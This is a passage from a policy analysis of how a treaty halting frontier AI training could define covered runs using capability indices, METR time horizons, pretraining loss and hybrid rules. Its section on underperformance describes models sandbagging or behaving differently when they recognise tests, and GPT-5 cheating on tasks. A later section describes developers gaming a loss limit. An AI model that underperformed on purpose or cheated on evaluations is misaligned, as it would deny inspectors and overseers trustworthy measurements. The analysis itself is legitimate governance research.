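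The power to pause a run over "worrisome" capabilities is the draft's closest thing to a working capability threshold, but it also lacks a measurement. That is partly a strength, because inspectors can respond to an ability that nobody thought to list. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so as drafted each could apparently block a pause of its own runs. Either country can block a run from starting, but neither can force a pause alone if a run turns out more capable than expected.

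The definition can still serve as a statement of purpose. The technical body, which can propose changes to the limits and to the list of permitted training methods, can refer to the definition for what those changes are supposed to prevent. A statement of purpose can remain useful through decades of technical change, longer than anyone should expect a test to remain useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

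Negotiators who want a number could use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results from many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together, using only the benchmark results.

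ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Under the formula, a model with an ECI of 140 has an expected score of about 25%, and a model at 150 about 72%. Small errors in forecasting a model's ECI can therefore change its expected score substantially. If a developer forecasts an ECI of 150 and could be wrong by five points either way, the expected score ranges from 48% to 88%.

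The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked second among the models Epoch AI tracked when it came out in November 2025, scores 152, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

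These figures can change after they are published. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly as results for other models come in, and that it may revisit the two fixed points. In November 2026 it also switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which produces a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. The switch moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. A change of that size matters little for research, but it could decide whether a model exceeds a treaty limit. Epoch AI's page on Claude Opus 4.5 gives the best score of any model as 173, not 174, and if the limit were 173.5, only the higher figure would exceed it.

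Minor technical choices matter too, and Tim H (2026) points out one in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The formula's predicted scores approach 100% but never reach it, so Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting the statistical model. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI would imply an ECI of about 178. Lowering perfect scores to 99% instead would reduce that to about 167. The effect on a published ECI would be smaller, because the index draws on many benchmarks and allows for noise, but a treaty would have to settle such details or appoint someone to do so.

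Two features of the index are more worrying for a halt. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. The model inspectors would most want to measure, one that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, would therefore have no ECI until somebody wrote harder tests. Highly specialised models can also score low even if they are very capable in their own field, so a system built to design viruses might score well below the limit.

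A treaty could avoid the shifting scale by naming a model instead of a number, and cover the training of anything more capable than, say, Claude Fable 5.2. The Bayesian method suits this, since negotiators could agree on the probability at which the ban applies. Epoch AI now puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. This is a serious objection to charts of AI progress but a weaker one to a legal line, because an inspector only needs to know which side of the line a model is on. But the parties would have to preserve the reference model for as long as the treaty lasted, so that inspectors could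 run it on tests created after its release.

AI Futures Project suggests that the US government use the ECI to monitor companies, ideally with some private benchmarks added to make gaming harder. It also considers an ECI limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research. A limit on use avoids the main obstacle, because the model already exists and auditors can test it. But AI Futures Project leans towards a simpler rule that would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

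### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model should complete half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter. To calculate both, METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records their times. It then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

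Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. This means the model had an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert that long, not that the model itself worked for nearly five hours.

Diplomats could understand a limit in these units, such as "no model that can do a week of skilled work", but they would have trouble predicting when models would reach it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recounts METR's finding earlier that year that horizons had been doubling every seven months, perhaps speeding up to every four in 2024. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. At the seven-month pace, models would have reached 27 hours around December 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*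 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

According to the second half of that update's title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tests have become too easy for the models. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and longer ones are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, before counting the cost of writing the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models usually match or beat the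 skilled people who attempt METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which leaves less human performance to measure them against.

Important work often has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon in hours would hide this unevenness, and a limit based on software tasks would be a poor measure of skill in virology.

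Estimates of time horizons are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time is robust but that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could have a horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

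An error of this kind would shift all models together, so it would do less damage if the treaty fixed the tasks and the human times on the drafting date. But then the tasks would become too easy, and METR could not replace them without reopening the treaty.

Negotiators should also be careful about how they interpret time horizons measured in hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores to hours. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, that rule would give a model with an ECI score of 169 a horizon of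 about 51 hours, nearly twice the 27 hours that METR reports for the best public models. The new tasks differ from the old, so the comparison is loose, but a treaty limit set on one scale could not safely be enforced on the other.

### How quickly a named test expires

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. When a benchmark is saturated, the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated in little more than a year. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score has since reached 100%.

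Suppose negotiators in July 2025 had agreed that a halt would cover the training of any model that would score above 50% on this test. That threshold was ten times the best score at the time, so it might have seemed generous. A halt activated in September 2026 would have covered every new frontier model, which may be what some of the parties wanted. But if they had hoped to allow models like GPT-6 Astra and stop much stronger ones, they could not have used the test to distinguish them, since both would score close to 100%. They would also have had to agree on whether the revised problems were the same test.

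SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, failed in a different way. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems beforehand makes scores too high, and faulty checks make them too low. An inspector could not correct for both without redoing the benchmark.

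Such faults appear to be common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Secrecy would keep a treaty's test out of training data, but each government would want to examine a test that could shut down its own projects. Showing both governments the questions may be enough to spoil the test.

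### Underperformance, cheating and access

Under a capability threshold, any government whose project was close to the line would share companies' incentive to sandbag, or make a model underperform on purpose. A model might also underperform without being told to if it can recognise that it is being tested, for instance because the instructions are unusually tidy or the files look artificial. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it could behave differently for inspectors than in use.

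Before GPT-5's release, METR checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on evaluations. It had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, but the review also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. The result is reassuring about GPT-5, but it depended on readable reasoning and OpenAI's cooperation, and METR said that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

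Underperformance makes it far harder to prove that a model is below a legal threshold than to prove that it is above. An honest pass shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean only that nobody got the model to use it during the test. Cheating weakens even a pass as evidence, because a developer accused of a violation could reply that its model found the answers instead of working them out. A treaty could put the burden of proof on the developer and let inspectors fine-tune the model, read its reasoning and repeat the test. That would make the threshold much harder to evade, but it would also give foreign inspectors close access to the most valuable models in the world.

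A treaty's inspectors would have to test models before release and without safeguards. Ordinary outside testing gives far less access than that. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards blocked some test questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One evaluator saw this happen on about 8% of tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and nobody outside Anthropic could independently evaluate the unreleased Claude Mythos 5.

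Developers may limit what even a trusted evaluator can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Chinese inspectors checking an American capability claim would ask to see much the same evidence.

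## Pretraining loss as the measure

Negotiators who find a count of operations too crude and capability tests too fragile could limit pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts text it did not see in training. OpenAI suggested loss as a shared measure for the industry in November 2026. Anthropic replied with its own data and several objections, so negotiators now have some evidence about how a loss limit would work.

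### What the number means

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on. The full name is cross-entropy loss. Log-perplexity is the same quantity, and perplexity is e^loss.

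*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss, and the perplexity is 10, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

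The unit of loss is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. A model's total loss over a text is also the size to which the model could compress it, because predictable text takes less space to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, builds on this equivalence to argue that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

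### Between compute and capability

Developers can use scaling laws to forecast loss before a large run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because no model of this kind can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate E and the other constants from small runs. A developer can then calculate the loss of a planned run and report it to inspectors, much as it would report planned compute.

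Inspectors could then measure the loss at each checkpoint. The loss usually falls gradually, so they would probably notice a run that was doing better than forecast before it reached the limit. An ability such as hacking a browser may appear with much less warning.

Loss also reflects improvements in architecture and data, which a count of operations misses. A developer that makes these improvements can reach the same loss with fewer operations, so a compute limit would let it build a better model, but a loss limit would not. For this reason, Tenobrus of METR, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

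But loss does not measure ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.51. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once. It gets one question wrong, yet its loss is only 0.10, because loss also falls when a model is more confident in a right answer.

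A loss limit would also be a poor fit for specialised models. A model trained only on medical scans can't predict text, so it would be outside the limit without an exemption. But so would a model trained only on virus genomes, which negotiators might very much want to cover.

### OpenAI's data and the "common limits"

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on 22 November 2026. The models run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, and OpenAI measured them all on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

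These differences are larger than they look because they are averages over every token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37% for the correct token, 0.76 to 47%, and 0.69 to 50%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. A loss limit has the advantage of covering capabilities that nobody has thought of, which a capability threshold cannot list. But because those capabilities are unknown, nobody can explain why the limit should be 0.70 rather than 0.72.

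Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage and reports that several OpenAI employees soon said it was not a specific proposal. Like Altman and Brockman's later version, the proposal specifies neither a limit nor who would check compliance.

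### How fast loss has been falling

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The choice of rate matters a great deal for a limit written in advance, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI nearly three years at the earlier rate but would take less than five months at the later one.

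The change of pace is less certain than it looks from the two lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted. METR also found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores in the years when loss hardly moved. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less than its reports.

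gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation of the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw criticises METR for leaving this out and calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the fast rate may be a one-off catch-up. Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

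Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. Thirteen models from one company, tested on one company's code, are still not much evidence for forecasting loss in 2036.

### Equal loss, unequal models

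Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with a loss curve for the Claude models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, so loss and capability scores can still improve together.

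They have often failed to do so. The Japanese news site oaoage lists Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index called AECI. (Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.) OpenAI's models differ even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
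| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect that gain, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not lower its pretraining loss either.

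Suppose negotiators in 2023, knowing that GPT-4's loss was 0.91, had agreed to stop the training of any model with a loss below 0.88 on OpenAI's dataset. The treaty would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. It would have kept allowing more capable models for years, since Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

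In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap for models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index from each model's loss before post-training and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best open models. If the result transfers to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

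That might be a worthwhile slowdown, but it is not a halt. If the same rate held for five years between drafting and activation, the best model at a fixed loss would gain about 35 points, more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Eighteen months of data is too little to extrapolate five years with much confidence, but even with half that gain, the limit would allow much more capable models at activation than it did when it was drafted.

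Kaplan warns that a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. This concern deserves weight because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including cheating that the grader misses.

Kaplan would rather track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data on all three with OpenAI and others.

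### The comparison problem

Companies split text into tokens in different ways, using software called a tokenizer, so loss per token depends on the tokenizer as well as on the model. Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same text, and both models predict it equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 nats each. The first laboratory's tokenizer splits the text into 1,300 tokens, so it reports a loss of 0.77 nats per token. The second laboratory's tokenizer splits it into 1,800 tokens, so it reports 0.56. If the treaty prohibited training to a loss below 0.70 nats per token, it would stop only the second laboratory.

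Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much nearer to any fixed limit. The two companies also measure loss with their own code on their own data, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the values.

The problem can arise even within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer split the test data into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from, say, 0.86 to 0.905. At the rate METR found for 2022 to 2025, that increase would hide about two years of progress.

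The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for everyone. If the text in the example takes up 4,000 bytes, both laboratories report 0.25 nats per byte. Ivanov used a tokenizer-independent measure of this kind, on data created after all the models' training cutoffs, and got much the same result with code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's test favours recent models because developers now train them on more code.

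Even if they count bytes, the parties would still have to agree on which text to use. A collection made up mostly of English would make a model trained mainly on Chinese look weaker than it is, which would let its developer train a more capable model without crossing the limit. The parties would also have to fix how much preceding text a model is given, because a model given the rest of a program can predict its last file better than one given only the previous page. To run the test, either the developer has to receive the text or the inspectors have to receive the model as it was before any post-training.

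The figures are also sensitive. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a treaty would require American and Chinese laboratories to disclose their figures to each other.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit on how low loss can go, they would want a capable model with high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

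In a less obvious version, the developer might add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and train the model to give it a 10% probability at every step. The probability of every real token would fall by a tenth, raising the loss by 0.105 (−ln 0.9), enough to move a model from 0.69 to almost 0.80. The developer could then block the token in use without reducing the model's capability. Inspectors could detect this and correct for it, but only with access to the model's full output.

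Larsen and colleagues expect competent auditors to catch crude attacks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to bring out anything the developer has hidden. They are less sure what counts as gaming, since a company might have an honest reason to switch to predicting several tokens at once or to train on data that worsens its loss. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a company could surely raise perplexity easily, with only trivial harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient, but replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game.

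Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, though they think other ways of pacing AI would be better. They think it could be part of a better scheme. Their main worries are that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and that post-training today's pretrained models might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They see the second problem as a reason to add more limits rather than reject this one.

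Their assessment concerns a standard that companies would adopt now and amend as they went along, so it applies only partly to a treaty drafted in advance. If developers game the wording of an industry standard, the companies can revise it within months, but a treaty's wording might sit unused for years and then have to work immediately. Pachocki himself concedes that loss is detached from evaluations anyone can act on, and that nobody knows its floor. Larsen and colleagues would slow down today, so they play down both difficulties as affecting only the timing of a slowdown, but negotiators setting a limit for an unknown year have to decide that timing.

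### Writing the limit years ahead

A bare number such as 0.70 would no longer be usable by the time of the halt. OpenAI's figure refers to its own private code, so the parties would need a shared dataset and a new number in any case. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make such a dataset fairly easily. Keeping it secret and representative for ten years would be much harder.

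The parties could lock the text away on the drafting date. It would have to be unpublished, so that no model could predict it from memory. Inspectors might bring it to each data centre on a sealed computer that reports only the total loss. But by 2036, programmers may have abandoned the languages and libraries of 2026. A model trained mainly on newer code could then predict the old files poorly while being far more capable than any model the negotiators knew.

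Alternatively, the treaty could prescribe a method of collecting fresh text, such as documents and code that people in both countries wrote in the three months before the test. Developers could not have trained on most of it. But fresh text may be easier or harder to predict than older text, and would probably become easier as AI systems wrote more of it. The same model could then fall above or below a fixed threshold in nats per byte depending on when it was tested.

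A reference model would correct for much of this drift. Suppose the treaty covers the training of any model whose loss per byte is at least 8% lower than that of a preserved 2026 model on the same fresh text. If the reference model scores 0.25, the limit is 0.23. If the next collection of text is harder and the reference model scores 0.27, the limit rises to about 0.248. Negotiators could choose the 8% by looking at models they already know, which is easier than guessing what will happen at a loss of 0.70.

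The old model would know nothing about events, products or software after 2026, though, so its loss on new text would tend to rise for reasons unrelated to ability. A new model of equal skill would score better because its knowledge was more recent, and after enough years it might fall under the ban. Inspectors could reduce the error by choosing text that depends little on recent knowledge, such as new mathematical proofs, but the test would then be less representative. The remaining error would at least make the limit stricter over time, whereas progress in post-training makes it looser, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

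## Hybrid definitions: combining tests

Limits on compute, capability and loss fail in different ways, so a definition that combines two of them could work better or worse than either alone. The result depends on whether the treaty covers runs that meet either test, covers only runs that meet both, or uses compute to choose which runs get a capability test.

### Either, both, or one after the other

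Suppose a compute threshold misses 20% of dangerous runs and a capability test misses 30%. If the errors are independent, a rule that covers a run when either test flags it misses 6% of dangerous runs (0.2 × 0.3). A rule that requires both tests to flag the run catches 56% (0.8 × 0.7) and misses 44%.

The "either" rule has more false alarms. Suppose the compute threshold also covers 10% of harmless runs and the capability test covers 5% of them. For the filter, suppose the drafters set a lower compute threshold that misses only 5% of dangerous runs but selects 40% of harmless ones for testing.

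| Rule | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 20% | 10% |
| Capability test alone | 30% | 5% |
| Either | 6% | 14.5% |
| Both | 44% | 0.5% |
| Low compute filter, then capability test | 33.5% | 2% |

If 50 of 1,000 runs were dangerous, the "either" rule would miss 3 dangerous runs and stop about 138 harmless ones. The "both" rule would miss 22 dangerous runs and stop about 5 harmless ones. Anyone who fears that a single run could cause extinction will prefer the "either" rule.

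A filter followed by a test is logically a "both" rule, since the treaty stops a run only if it meets both criteria. It costs less to operate than testing every model, and the drafters can set a low threshold because crossing it leads only to a test. But it misses at least as many dangerous runs as the capability test alone.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a treaty under which auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. That judgment would in effect both trigger the halt and define what it stops. A government acting in bad faith would dispute what counts as "unacceptable" or pressure its own national institute.

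The effect of a hybrid definition depends heavily on what happens to a training run while testers are undecided. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures that begin automatically at a compute threshold, as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Under a halt that followed this approach, a run above the threshold would stay stopped until a test cleared it, so an inconclusive result would no longer favour the developer.

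The 6% figure is probably too low, because the two tests tend to miss the same runs. A model built only to design viruses could fall below both a compute threshold and a limit on a general capability index. A new training method could keep a run under the compute threshold and produce abilities that nobody had thought to test for. Deliberate evasion causes the most overlap, since a government that hides part of a run's compute will presumably also give inspectors a model that underperforms. If half the runs that the compute threshold misses also escape the capability test, "either" misses 10% and "both" misses 40%. If all of them do, "either" misses 20%, which is no better than compute alone.

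Some errors do offset each other. The models best able to recognise a test and underperform on it are probably large, so a compute threshold would cover them anyway.

The choice between "either" and "both" matters more when years separate drafting from activation. Suppose that by activation, better algorithms have raised the share of dangerous runs that the compute threshold misses from 20% to 60%. If the two tests' errors are independent, an "either" rule would then miss 18% of dangerous runs and a "both" rule would miss 72%. An outdated capability test can instead make an "either" rule too broad. If every routine model of 2036 can pass the 2026 test, the rule will cover them all.

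Capability tests cannot be run until there is a checkpoint, so under an "either" rule a training run could begin lawfully and become covered halfway through. The treaty would have to say whether the developer must then delete the checkpoint, seal it or merely stop training. To avoid coverage under this rule, an uncooperative government would have to rebut both the count and the test result. Under a "both" rule it would need to rebut only one, so it could accept the count and dispute the test for months.

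### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into that category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless someone shows otherwise, so nobody has to measure them first.

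The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The developer has to make the case, and the duties apply in the meantime. Promised safeguards don't count, because a model with safeguards still has the capabilities.
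4. The Commission may also designate a model that is below the number, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.
5. The developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

Designation can cover models below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act's presumption does not apply to it, but the Commission could designate it on evidence that it matched the leading models. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute, which the Commission may infer from the cost, time or energy of training. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act does not set weights for these criteria.

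This discretion is useful to a single regulator that supervises companies. In a halt treaty, a government whose project had just been designated would call the decision political, and without weights or cut-offs for the criteria, that claim would be hard to disprove. Designation may also come too late because, according to the recital, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. A treaty body could still use a late designation to stop further training of that model and others like it.

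The rebuttal could work better under a halt, if the run stayed stopped while the parties argued. A developer in bad faith would claim its model was narrow and might support the claim with forecasts from its own staff. There is little practical experience to learn from. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

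The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities may be more useful to treaty drafters than the procedure. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, even if the Commission never uses its power to change the number. A treaty could similarly cover any training expected to match or exceed the most advanced models that exist on the activation date, so that negotiators would not have to guess a figure years ahead. The comparison would need to be tied to that date, because otherwise a country outside the treaty could raise the limit for everyone by training a better model.

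### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, separates the ban from the lists that inspectors use. Its definition of chemical weapons includes all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

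A water company may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with chlorine has made a chemical weapon. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules, which list chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 contains substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 3 contains substances that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

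A chemical can be a weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention without being on any of its schedules. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which no schedule named at the time. The convention already banned it as a weapon because of its purpose. The following year, the member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 by a procedure simpler than amending the treaty.

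An AI treaty on this model might ban "all training of AI models, except for permitted purposes, as long as the data, methods and scale are consistent with those purposes". Separate schedules would list the runs that developers must declare, for example all runs above 10^23 FLOP. If the number in a schedule became outdated, inspectors would check the wrong runs for a time, but the scope of the ban would not change.

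The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check the stated purpose. If a company says it is training a model to read X-rays, a run of 10^22 operations on medical scans would fit that purpose, but a run of 10^25 operations on general text and programming exercises would not. Inspectors would judge this using what is known at the activation date, so the rule could also apply to methods invented after the treaty was written.

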